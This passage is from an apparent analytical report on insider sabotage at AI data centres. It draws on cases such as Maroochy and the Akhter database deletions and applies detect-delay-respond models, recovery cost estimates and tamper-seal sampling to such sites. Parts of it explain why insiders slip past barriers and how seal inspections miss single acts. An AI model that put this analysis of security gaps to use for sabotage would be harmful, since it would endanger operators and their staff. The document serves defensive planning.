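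Abdulkarim faces one state count of aggravated arson, six state counts of arson of a structure, and a federal arson charge that carries five to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 13 April. CBS News' *California Kimberly-Clark warehouse arson suspect pleads not guilty to state charges* reported that federal prosecutors would let the state case go first and that the next hearing was due on 6 May. No court had tested the evidence at that point. A criminal trial may establish who started the fire without examining why a fire in one part of the warehouse could destroy 1.2 million square feet, which owners of similar buildings would most want to know.

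### After the job ends: Maroochy and the Akhter brothers

The saboteurs at Maroochy and Opexus had just left their jobs, so they were strictly outsiders. Their cases still belong in this section because everything they used came from those jobs.

Vitek Boden had supervised the installation of a computerised control system for the sewage network of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He worked for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, and never for the council. He resigned in December 1999 after relations with the company deteriorated, then applied for a job with the council, which rejected him. Between February and April 2000 he interfered with the control system at least 46 times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

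For weeks, staff attributed the trouble to faults in the new system. Then an engineer studied the system's records and concluded that a person was causing it. On 23 April police stopped Boden's car and found the equipment he had used. A jury convicted him in 2001. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay the council A$13,111 towards the clean-up, well below the full cost to the council and the contractor.

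*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008), by Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, examines which standard safeguards might have helped in the incident. One weakness it identifies is that the council's contract with Hunter Watertech did not adequately set out the contractor's responsibilities for security. A data centre owner can have the same problem with the firms that install its cooling and power controls. Those firms' staff learn how the systems work, and the owner may not know when one of them leaves on bad terms.

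Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a contractor that supplies software to more than 45 US government agencies. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* (Sims) reports that Opexus ran background checks before hiring them but later admitted that the checks were not thorough enough. Their record was discovered when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did its own check on Sohaib, according to The Washington Times (2025). Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

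The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. and that he tried and failed to connect five minutes later. Muneeb's connection still worked, and prosecutors say he deleted about 96 databases of government information, held on servers in Ashburn, Virginia, between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m. The department's later announcement, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, attributes the deletions to both brothers and spreads them over several hours. In both accounts, the company left one brother's access open long enough for the databases to be deleted.

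Some agencies permanently lost the public records requests they had received between 14 and 18 February, and another lost a month of requests, according to Bloomberg reporting repeated in The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. No total cost has been published. Opexus told Axios that it had taken "meaningful steps" to improve security but did not describe them (*Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases*).

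Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the case page *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. His brother Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He went to trial, and on 7 May a jury convicted him of password trafficking, illegal possession of firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

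Sims adds that Muneeb has since written letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea. The Justice Department first gave 9 September as Sohaib's sentencing date. By July its case page listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December, without naming the brother.

This was a digital crime, so it provides no evidence about how well doors, guards or cameras work. It was also probably faster than physical sabotage would have been. Someone who wanted to wreck 96 servers by hand would first have to get back into the building, where colleagues might see him. But an operator can often restore deleted data from a copy, while a damaged transformer needs repair or replacement.

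The failure to cut off both men at once does apply to physical access. A technician at a data centre may hold a badge, a key, a network account and a remote login to the building management system, and different departments may be responsible for each. If he works for a contractor, the data centre's owner may not learn that he has lost his job until the contractor tells them. The remote login deserves particular attention because a dismissed worker could use it to affect cooling or doors from home.

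Earlier, while Sohaib was working as a contractor at the State Department, the brothers tried to install a device there that would give them remote access to its systems. The device broke during the attempt, according to Federal Times' *Twins sentenced for hacking into State Department networks* (2015). An operator that leaves physical and computer security to separate teams could miss a plan like this, since each team would see only part of it.

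### What recurs, and how much it explains

The table compares the six cases. The entries for Kimberly-Clark are allegations.

| Case | Position | Workplace grievance | Recent loss of job | Warnings beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koeberg, 1982 | Worked on contract | No, the motive was political | Not a factor | Earlier removal of plans, unnoticed |
| Maroochy, 2000 | Contractor's former employee | Yes | Resigned, then turned down by the council | A sour departure |
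| USS Miami, 2012 | Shipyard employee | None known | No | None recognised |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Akhter, 2025 | Contractor's employees | Yes, dismissal | Dismissed minutes earlier | Convictions from 2015 |
| Kimberly-Clark, 2026 | Contractor's employee | Yes, pay | No | None reported |

Contractor status recurs most often. In four of the five cases with a known culprit or a suspect, he worked, or had worked, for a contractor or on contract. This sounds damning until one asks how many of the people on such sites are contractors. Suppose, as an illustrative figure, that 70% are, and that contractors are no more likely than anyone else to commit sabotage. The chance that at least four of five culprits would be contractors is then

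$$5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.53$$

So the pattern would appear more than half the time even if contractors posed no special risk. Whether someone counts as a contractor also depends on which organisation is describing them. The Akhters were contractors to the government agencies but employees of Opexus, which had to cut off their access. The better reason to worry about contractors is that the site's owner usually knows less about them and finds out later when something goes wrong.

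A workplace grievance appears in three of the six cases, and loss of a job in two. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders in critical infrastructure, in which 92% of the incidents followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Six cases are too few to contradict that figure, and the two samples cover different kinds of sabotage. A dismissed programmer may be able to do harm from home, whereas most physical sabotage requires someone who can still enter the site.

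Neither number measures how many people with a grievance become saboteurs. Almost every large employer has staff who feel underpaid or badly treated, and nearly all of them will never damage anything. An operator that treated every complaint as a threat would mostly investigate innocent people and discourage the rest from complaining. Dismissals are much easier to plan for than resentment because the employer chooses the date. The Akhter case shows the danger of a dismissal plan that covers only one of two brothers.

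Bunn and Sagan's guide draws ten lessons from past failures, most of them phrased as warnings against comfortable assumptions. It was published in April 2014, before the Doel, Akhter and Kimberly-Clark cases, so those three are a somewhat fairer test of its lessons than the incidents it was based on.

These cases support several of the guide's lessons. The guide warns against relying on background checks, and Opexus ran checks before it hired twin brothers with convictions for hacking. It also warns against assuming that insiders never conspire. Many safeguards depend on one employee noticing what another is doing, and the brothers' shared criminal record made that a weak protection at Opexus. The guide also urges organisations to limit the damage from sabotage as well as try to prevent it. The warehouse fire supports that advice, whoever started it, because the owner lost the whole building.

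Bunn and Sagan's lesson about "red flags" is harder to judge. They argue that organisations see warning signs and fail to act on them, often because individuals have little reason to speak up. One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had called him a "ticking time bomb", yet his superiors gave him good evaluations and passed him on to the next posting.

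The Akhters' convictions are an unusually clear red flag of this sort. The evidence in the other cases is thinner. Nobody has reported that Abdulkarim's managers ignored a warning, and many people who don't set fires have anxiety, as Fury did. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, once the culprit is known. A proper test of red flags would need to include cases in which a manager noticed a problem, acted on it and no sabotage followed. Those cases rarely become public, so there is no good way to tell how often a red flag is a false alarm.

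*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* uses cases chosen because something had gone badly wrong. A single conspiracy is enough to support a lesson such as "don't assume that conspiracies are impossible". A data centre operator can use these cases to decide what to prepare for, but not to estimate how likely any of it is.

### How often it happens at data centres

Published counts of physical incidents at data centres are very low. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, cites five reported incidents of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016, compared with dozens of major data breaches from cyberattacks in the first half of 2023. The count includes theft and does not separate insiders from outsiders, so anywhere from none to all five of the incidents could be sabotage by insiders.

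People in the industry nonetheless worry about it. In the AFCOM survey reported in *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026), 61% of respondents named human threats among their top concerns, and 58% named ransomware. Human threats came first for the first time in ten years. Over the previous one to two years, 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements, most commonly by adding surveillance, vetting suppliers and contractors more strictly, and strengthening the perimeter and access controls.

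The survey measures concern, which can rise without any change in the number of incidents. News of attacks elsewhere or the price of the equipment might be enough to raise it. Kleyman notes that a single server system with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators can cost roughly half a million dollars, so the same act would destroy far more value than it would have a decade ago. The gap between human threats and ransomware is also only three percentage points. With an illustrative sample of 200 respondents, the margin of error on each figure would be about seven points either way, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

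The count is probably too low. Data centre owners sell reliability, so they have little to gain from telling customers that an employee damaged a cooling pump. If the employee resigns quietly and no service fails, there may be no police report or court case. Contracts and security rules may forbid staff to discuss the incident. Owners may also mistake covert sabotage for ordinary wear and so never report it.

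In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern who had maliciously interfered with the training of a research model. It disclosed this only after rumours spread online, and denied claims that the interference had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost many millions of dollars. The sabotage was digital, and outsiders still rely on the company's own account of the damage.

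A simple formula shows what such gaps do to a count. Let *N* be the true number of incidents, *d* the share that owners recognise as deliberate, and *r* the share of those that become public. Then

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times d \times r$$

Suppose, for illustration, that five incidents are reported publicly. If owners recognise half of all incidents and one in five of those becomes public, the true total is 5 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 50. If owners recognise 90% and half of those become public, the total is about 11. Nobody has measured either share, so five reports are compatible with both totals and many others.

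Fifty incidents would be ten times the published number, but that may still be a low rate. If 5,000 data centres operated throughout the decade, they would total 50,000 years of operation, and 50 incidents would mean one per site every thousand years. A rate of one per site every hundred years would require 500 incidents, with 99% of them hidden. That is hard to believe of fires and major power failures, which customers notice and officials often investigate, but easier to believe of small acts that look like ordinary faults. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about covert sabotage and about minor damage that an owner can repair before anyone asks.

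If some incidents go unreported, the true number is higher than the recorded one, but it may still be small. Secrecy could explain a low count, but so could an absence of sabotage, so secrecy alone is not evidence that sabotage is common. Mission Critical quotes researchers at the Uptime Institute who consider a lack of incidents "a sign of success", but a low count could also mean that few people tried or that sabotage went unnoticed. The count can also be too high if investigators mistake a fault for an attack.

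The decade from 2006 to 2016 is a poor guide to the present because it ended before anyone had built an AI data centre on the current scale, with billions of dollars of accelerators in one place and thousands of contractors' workers passing through during construction. One insider attack per site every thousand years is a low enough rate for most businesses, but an owner with a hundred such sites would average one every ten years. If an attack struck the largest training cluster, the loss could resemble that of the USS Miami.

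## Why barriers and alarms work less well against insiders

Fences, locked doors and alarms give responders time to stop an intruder. An insider with a valid badge can pass most of them without raising an alarm, which leaves little time to stop him. Nuclear security engineers can calculate this difference with a method developed largely at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Data centre operators can use the same method, although its standard form is better suited to analysing attacks by outsiders than by insiders.

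### Detect, delay, respond

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) divides a protection system into three functions. Detection means discovering what an attacker is doing, delay means slowing him down, and response means bringing enough people to the right place to stop him. Garcia's *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a textbook by a Sandia engineer, takes the same approach.

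A system detects an intrusion only if a sensor reacts, the alarm reaches an operator, and the operator judges that it is not a false alarm. Patrolling guards are unlikely to notice an intrusion themselves, according to Whitehead and colleagues, so sites rely on sensors and use cameras to check what set them off.

Too many false alarms make operators careless. One remedy is to install two sensors of different types and raise an alarm only if both react within *T* minutes of each other. If their nuisance alarms are unrelated and occur $n_1$ and $n_2$ times an hour, the combined rate per hour is

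$$\frac{T}{60} \times n_1 \times n_2$$

Suppose two sensors each raise one nuisance alarm an hour, and the system sounds an alarm only when both trigger within the same minute. The pair then raises one nuisance alarm every 60 hours. But an intruder who gets past either sensor raises no alarm, so two sensors that each detect 90% of intruders would together detect only 81%, if they miss independently.

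*Access Delay*, a chapter of Garcia's book, points out that sites need delay because they can rarely afford to post guards beside everything valuable. But delay is useful only after detection. A wall that takes an hour to break through gives responders no extra time if nobody notices the attempt.

The model leaves out deterrence, which Whitehead and colleagues consider nearly impossible to measure. They also warn against assuming that a site with no attacks must have deterred them. Garcia sees little value in deterrence for protecting an asset, according to the summary in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013), but it may be more useful against insiders than this suggests. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if he is likely to be identified, and his employer already has his name, photograph and address.

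### Timely detection

Whitehead and colleagues prefer to measure timely detection, which is detection early enough for responders to arrive before the damage is done. They prefer it because a site's total delay and its overall chance of detecting an intruder can both mislead. Any delay before the alarm gives responders no extra time, and even a very sensitive sensor is no help if it detects the attacker ten seconds before they finish.

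Suppose an attacker has to pass several sensors. Sensor *i* detects him with probability $p_i$, and from that point he needs time $t_i$ to finish. Let $T_R$ be the response time, from the first alarm to the responders' arrival, including the time an operator takes to check the alarm. A sensor gives responders enough time only if $t_i > T_R$. The critical detection point is the last place on the route where the attacker's remaining time exceeds $T_R$.

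Each sensor misses the attacker with probability $1 - p_i$. If the sensors miss independently, the chance that all the useful ones miss him is the product of these probabilities. Responders arrive in time unless that happens, so the probability of interruption is

$$P_I = 1 - \prod_{i:\,t_i > T_R} (1 - p_i)$$

The product excludes sensors beyond the critical detection point because anyone responding to their alarms would arrive too late. These sensors may still help investigators later.

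*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented a version of this calculation, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's book, also includes the chance that the alarm message reaches the responders. If that chance is 95% and one radio link carries every alarm, the probability of interruption cannot exceed 95%, however good the sensors are.

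### An outsider and an insider at the same site

Here is an illustrative site with three sensors. The last column gives the time an attacker still needs after passing each one.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 300 seconds |
| Door | 0.8 | 180 seconds |
| Hall sensor | 0.9 | 60 seconds |

If responders need 240 seconds, only the fence gives them enough time, and the probability of interrupting an outsider is 0.5. If they need 120 seconds, the fence and the door both count:

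$$P_I = 1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.8) = 0.9$$

The chance that at least one of the three sensors detects the outsider is 0.99 in both cases. A manager who looked only at that figure would think the site's security was excellent, even though responders who take 240 seconds to arrive would be too late half the time.

If the attacker is an insider whose job allows him through the fence and the door, the equipment there may record his arrival, but nobody has a reason to treat the record as an alarm. Only the hall sensor can raise an alarm, and it leaves 60 seconds, which is too little time for either group of responders. The probability of interruption is therefore 0. If his job also takes him into the hall, an operator may see nothing unusual when that sensor detects him.

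A better hall sensor would not change the result, because even a perfect one would leave only 60 seconds for the response. The owner has to shorten the response or add delay after the alarm. With a 120-second response, adding 70 seconds of delay between the hall sensor and the equipment would raise the chance of interrupting the insider from 0 to 0.9, and the outsider from 0.9 to 0.99. Adding the same delay at the fence, before any sensor had detected anyone, would not change either chance.

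The IAEA recommends locks and restraints close to the equipment, provided that people or devices monitor the area. It adds that an insider should not be able to use these barriers to delay responders. Such barriers do little to stop a technician who needs the key for daily work.

Real response times vary. The EASI method uses an average and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, instead of one fixed time. Suppose the response takes 240 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, follows a normal distribution, and the attacker's times stay fixed. Responders then have an 84% chance of arriving in time after a fence alarm, 16% after a door alarm and about 0.1% after a hall alarm. Weighting each by the chance that the first alarm comes from that sensor gives

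$$P_I \approx (0.5 \times 0.84) + (0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.16) + (0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.001) \approx 0.48$$

For the insider the figure is about 0.1%, so allowing for variation barely changes either result. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives two alarm response times, 5 and 15 minutes, and even 5 minutes would be far too slow for this insider.

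Sabotage is also harder to interrupt than theft. A thief has to carry the goods out, so searches and sensors at the exit give the site another chance to catch him. Many data centres search people for stolen parts as they leave, but by then a saboteur has already done the damage.

A person with remote access to the building management system may not have to pass any physical barrier. The IAEA warns that an insider with high-level computer privileges might remotely affect several separate pieces of equipment at once. It therefore advises operators to focus on prevention, detection and response for such systems instead of relying on delay.

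The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to stop when someone confronts him, whereas an outsider prepared to use force may require an armed response. A colleague already in the hall could confront the insider in seconds. In the example, a colleague who reached him within 30 seconds of a hall alarm would raise the probability of interruption from 0 to 0.9. The colleague would have to recognise that something was wrong, be willing to speak up, and not be part of the plot.

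### Guessed probabilities, adaptable attackers and slow sabotage

Critics can fairly call the probabilities in these calculations guesses. A manufacturer may have tested a fence sensor in good weather against people who were not trying very hard to avoid it. The risk from insiders is even harder to quantify. Camp and Williams, two Sandia researchers, note that few insider cases at nuclear sites are public, which makes it difficult to find causes or patterns. Whitehead and colleagues also acknowledge that when two experts disagree about whether responders would defeat an attacker, there may be no way to tell which is right.

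Ranges reflect the uncertainty in detection probabilities better than single figures do. Suppose the fence detects between 30% and 70% of intruders and the door between 60% and 90%. With a 120-second response, the probability of interrupting the outsider is then between 0.72 and 0.97, which is too wide a range to distinguish a good site from a mediocre one. With the same response time, the probability of interrupting the insider is 0 whatever the detection probabilities of the fence, door and hall sensor. The conclusion about insiders therefore depends mostly on the timings, and a site can measure its response time with a stopwatch.

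Full exercises, in which mock attackers face mock responders, test whether the parts work together. They are expensive, so a site may hold only a few. If responders arrived in time in all five exercises, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, because a site with that rate would have a 5% chance of five successes. Testing a single sensor or alarm link is cheaper, so staff can do it often enough to get a useful estimate of its reliability.

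Attackers also adapt, which the model partly accounts for. It assumes that the attacker avoids detection until the critical detection point and then hurries. The site's rating is based on the route with the lowest probability of interruption, so a strong door does not improve the rating if the wall beside it is weak.

However, the calculation can include only routes that someone has thought of, and its sensors may not fail independently. The IAEA observes that insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and may tamper with the protection equipment beforehand. If there is a 10% chance that someone has disabled both the fence and the door sensors, the probability of interrupting the outsider with a 120-second response falls from 0.9 to 0.81, even though the sensors perform as well as before when nobody has disabled them.

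Staff can reduce this risk by testing security equipment after maintenance, before it goes back into service, and by investigating every outage as possible interference. The IAEA also recommends working through scenarios that pair a specific target with an insider who has specific access, authority and knowledge. Such scenarios are more informative than imagining a generic insider who can do anything, but groups of insiders allow so many combinations that no site can examine them all.

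Slow sabotage is a bigger problem for the model. An insider can spread preparations over months, do them in an unexpected order, or do one thing and wait to see whether anyone notices. There may be no continuous route from fence to target and no single moment from which to time the attack. The IAEA accepts that the idea of a path or timeline may not apply to insiders at all.

But slow sabotage also gives the defender more time. If a plan takes eight weeks and someone discovers it in the second, a response that takes days can still come in time. The IAEA therefore wants staff to look for signs of preparation, such as an attempt to enter an area without permission, a prohibited item at a checkpoint, or a request for information the person does not need for their job. Several of these signs together may be harder to explain innocently than any one alone.

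Repeated acts also give staff repeated chances to notice. Suppose a plan has ten visible steps, and each has a 10% chance of leading to a proper investigation. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If busy staff dismiss most oddities and have only a 1% chance of detecting the insider at each step, their chance of doing so over ten steps is about 10%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the chances are independent, but colleagues who have accepted one strange act may accept the next more readily. Staff at Maroochy had dozens of opportunities to recognise Boden's interference, but for weeks they attributed it to faults.

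Looking for preparation is the best defence against slow sabotage, but it works only if someone collects the small signs and has time to investigate them. It doesn't help when an insider acts on impulse, as Fury did, or when the preparation looks exactly like his normal work. In those cases, the operator's first clear sign may be the damage.

### Risk when nobody can stop the act in time

Risk is the likelihood of an attack, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, multiplied by its consequence. Whitehead and colleagues write it as

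$$R = F_A \times [1 - (P_I \times P_N)] \times C$$

Here $F_A$ is the frequency of attacks, $P_N$ is the chance that responders defeat an attacker once they reach him, and *C* is the consequence. The part in square brackets is the attacker's chance of success. At a nuclear plant, *C* usually concerns a release of radiation, while a data centre owner can measure it in money or lost computing time.

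Attack frequency is the hardest term to estimate, and Whitehead and colleagues caution against simply extrapolating from past attacks. A low frequency can also be falsely reassuring. Scott Sagan argues that insider threats are unlikely on any given day but likely over time, according to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*.

When $P_I$ is 0, the insider's chance of success is 1, and better-trained guards cannot lower it because they arrive too late. The owner can still try to make an attack less likely, through vetting and decent working conditions for example, or make it less costly. For an overt attack on a training cluster, the cost is roughly

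$$C = h \times (L + D) + M$$

where *h* is the value of an hour of the cluster's time, *L* is the number of hours of work lost since the last checkpoint, *D* is the number of hours the cluster stands idle, and *M* is the repair bill. Suppose *h* is $100,000, *M* is $5 million, and a replacement part takes 30 days to arrive. The table gives the loss under different preparations. All the figures are illustrative, and they leave out the cost of the preparations themselves.

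| Preparation | Work lost | Idle time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint every 5.5 hours, no spare | 2.75 hours | 720 hours | $77.3 million |
| Checkpoint every hour, no spare | 0.5 hours | 720 hours | $77.1 million |
| Checkpoint every hour, spare part in stock | 0.5 hours | 72 hours | $12.3 million |
| Checkpoint every hour, second site ready in a day | 0.5 hours | 24 hours | $7.5 million |

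More frequent checkpoints save little here because the cluster is idle for a month. They matter far more when interruptions are short and frequent, or when a second site is ready to take over. A spare part saves about $65 million in this example by shortening the stoppage. The second site saves slightly more, but keeping tens of thousands of accelerators idle for an emergency is expensive. Moving less urgent work off machines already in use is cheaper, if customers' contracts allow it.

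The IAEA advises operators to keep spare parts away from the installed equipment, behind their own barriers, and to check them often. Otherwise one insider could destroy both. It also recommends practising repairs and storing recovery files in a separate area with controlled access. Spreading backup equipment around the site also helps, because an attacker then has to disable several things instead of one, which takes longer and gives others more chances to notice.

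### Should recovery come before guards and fences?

Kroll's *Data Center Security* (2026) argues that the main focus of data centre security has shifted from guards, gates and cameras towards resilience and coordinated response, though it says the older controls still matter. The article gives no figures to support the claimed shift, and Kroll is a consultancy that sells help with resilience. Under a stronger version of the argument, operators would fund recovery first and spend only what is left on guards and fences.

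The illustrative figures above show why this is attractive. Suppose a site faces a 1% chance each year of an attack by the insider and a 1% chance of an attack by the outsider, and that responders always stop anyone they reach in time. With a $77 million consequence and a 240-second response, the expected annual loss is

$$0.01 \times 1 \times 77 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 77 \approx 1.16 \text{ million dollars}$$

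Halving the response time to 120 seconds lowers the annual loss to about $0.85 million, but it helps only against the outsider. Stocking a spare part that reduces the consequence to $12 million lowers the annual loss to $0.18 million and helps against both the insider and the outsider. With the spare in stock, the faster response saves only about another $50,000 a year.

The order of spending depends on the assumptions. If outsiders were ten times as likely to attack as insiders, the faster response would save about $3.1 million a year and the spare part about $3.9 million, so the better first purchase would depend on what each one cost. A fence may also keep out curious trespassers and petty thieves, whom the calculation does not include.

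Recovery also works without anyone knowing what caused the damage. A spare pump is equally useful after sabotage, a manufacturing defect or a flood, so an owner can justify buying one even if sabotage seems very unlikely. After the Gulf drone strikes, customers with copies of their data elsewhere could resume work long before AWS repaired its buildings.

But if nobody identifies the insider who caused the damage, he may return for his next shift and damage the replacement. The IAEA therefore advises operators to investigate the cause of an outage while they repair it. The investigation requires access records, cameras and people who can interpret them, so an owner who cut spending on detection to buy spare parts might have to replace the same part repeatedly. Repairs also cannot undo injuries from a fire or retrieve secrets that an intruder copied.

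Spares are a poor solution for equipment that is expensive, custom-built or slow to replace. Manufacturers often build large power transformers to order, which can take a year or more. An owner with several sites may be able to share one spare between them, but only if the transformers are compatible and a crew can move something that heavy. No operator keeps a spare for every accelerator in use. *C* is hard to reduce for such equipment, so spending on barriers, surveillance and a quick response is easier to justify.

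Corrupted results are harder still, because they can spoil every checkpoint saved between the start of the interference and its discovery. If an insider's interference lasts ten days, the lost work alone is worth $24 million at $100,000 an hour. If the owner deletes checkpoints after a week to save storage, there may be no sound copy left. A second site does not help if it loads the same corrupted checkpoint. If the developer has already released the model, it cannot undo what customers did with the wrong answers.

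## Seals, enclosures and tamper sensors

Seals, enclosures and tamper sensors can help the owner discover sabotage that corrupts results without stopping the machines. Engineers developed most of them to protect secret keys or verify arms treaties, so their value against sabotage varies a good deal.

### One cabinet, protected in different ways

Tamper-evident equipment shows afterwards that someone has opened or altered it. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to open. Tamper-responsive equipment senses tampering and acts automatically, for example by raising an alarm or erasing keys. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same categories, but treats sensing and responding separately, and notes that one product may combine several.

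If a technician opens a locked server cabinet without permission on Monday night, an inspector may find on Friday that the numbered seal across its door is broken. The owner then learns, four days late, that someone opened the cabinet, but still has to find out who.

If the cabinet has a thick steel door and a good lock instead, the technician may need 20 minutes rather than one, but if he gets in without leaving a mark, nobody will know. A switch on the door, connected to the guards' control room, would alert them while he is still there. The same switch could make the server erase its encryption keys, which would protect the data even if the guards were slow.

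Of seals, steel doors and tamper switches, only the switches detect tampering in time for a response. A steel door is more useful with a switch, because it then delays a technician attempting sabotage after the alarm has gone off, unless he carries the key for his work.

### Seals and their inspection

A seal closes an opening and shows whether anyone has opened it since the last check. It may be thin enough to break by hand, because it is meant to leave evidence. Each seal needs a unique mark, such as a serial number or a random pattern that is hard to reproduce. Staff photograph each seal when they fit it and record its number, location and the time. The seal reveals tampering only if an inspector later compares it with that record and looks for damage to the seal, its fastening and the surrounding surface.

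Fibre-optic seals use a loop of optical fibre threaded through the parts that must stay closed. In the passive type, the loop is a bundle of many fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light sent in at one end produces a unique pattern at the other, which the inspector compares with an earlier photograph. The active type sends pulses of light round the loop and records the time of every interruption. An active seal that also transmits an alarm is tamper-responsive as well as tamper-evident.

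Vulnerability assessors have found many seals weaker than their makers claimed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still consider seals worth using on AI accelerators, because it would probably be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. They are writing about treaties under which inspectors would check how a country uses its chips.

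Inspecting every seal takes a lot of labour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices in data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 10,000 seals, that inspectors check 500 of them, and that an inspector who examines an opened seal recognises it 80% of the time. The chance of finding one particular opened seal is

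$$p = \frac{500}{10{,}000} \times 0.8 = 0.04$$

If someone has opened 20 seals, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{20} \approx 0.56$$

With 100 opened seals, the chance rises to about 98%. Sampling therefore finds mass tampering but usually misses a single act. Treaty inspectors can accept this because a country would have to alter many accelerators to hide a large training run, whereas a saboteur may need to alter only one.

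Repeating the inspection helps somewhat. If inspectors check a new random sample every month, they have about a 39% chance of finding the single opened seal within a year. This estimate holds only if they miss opened seals by chance. If one opening in five leaves no visible trace, repeated inspections will never find those openings.

Inspectors also sometimes reject intact seals. If they wrongly reject 1% of them, each round of 500 inspections produces about five false findings. When one seal at the site has been opened, only about one in 126 rejected seals is the opened one. The owner needs a second, more careful examination before accusing anyone.

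### Switches, meshes and the FIPS levels

Door sensors usually consist of a magnet and a switch. They are cheap and reliable, but they detect only when the door they are fitted to opens. Vibration sensors can detect someone drilling into a cabinet or striking it, but fans, trolleys and building work can also trigger them.

Hardware security modules, which banks and cloud companies use to store valuable encryption keys, need closer protection. Amazon's module for its key management service has a hard metal case with a removable cover. An internal switch causes the module's secrets to be erased, according to documents that Staat and colleagues cite.

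IBM's 4767 cryptographic coprocessor has a conductive mesh wrapped around its electronics. A circuit inside measures the mesh's electrical properties, such as its resistance. Breaking a conductor changes the measurement, which triggers the module to erase its keys. The module also has temperature and voltage sensors.

A tamper-sensing mesh of this kind has to stay powered from the day the module leaves a trusted factory, even while it sits in a warehouse, so the module needs a battery. Such monitoring systems generally have to treat a loss of power as tampering, because nobody can verify what happened while the sensors were off. Meshes are also complicated to manufacture, and nobody can reseal one after opening it.

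FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that handle encryption. It defines four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, for example from seals or coatings, or locks that resist picking |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
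| 4 | Protection on every side, with erasure of secrets after penetration from any direction, and defences against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Amazon's module provides Level 3 physical security and IBM's holds Level 4, both under the previous version of the standard. Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Manufacturers publish little about their designs, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well these devices would withstand a government's experts.

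The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. It also calls for tamper protection around the accelerators' computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during calculations.

FIPS levels measure how well a module protects secrets. A module that erases its keys and stops working has behaved as the standard requires, even if an entire data centre depends on it. An owner who worries mainly about interruptions cannot assume that a higher level is better.

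### Enclosures that yield their own key

A newer type of enclosure doesn't need a battery. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues studied a foil that wraps around a circuit board in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The foil has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, which cross at 256 places. Each crossing can store a tiny electric charge, and the amount varies slightly because of manufacturing differences, so every foil has a different pattern. Engineers call this kind of physical fingerprint a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

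When the device starts, it measures differences between the crossings and obtains 128 numbers. It converts these into a key that decrypts its other secrets. If someone drilled through the foil while the power was off, the numbers will have changed, so the device computes the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

But temperature also changes the numbers. Garb and colleagues used measurements from 50 wrap-around foils and 115 flat covers built on the same principle. On their scale, the numbers in the covers have a standard deviation of 2,241 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 129. Warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C changed most numbers by up to 700 points and some by up to 1,500. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes.

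The device therefore has to correct errors caused by heat but not those caused by a drill. If it corrects too little, a warm machine locks itself. If it corrects too much, a damaged enclosure still yields the right key. Garb and colleagues designed a code for this purpose. In simulations, it left an attacker with about $2^{100}$ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try.

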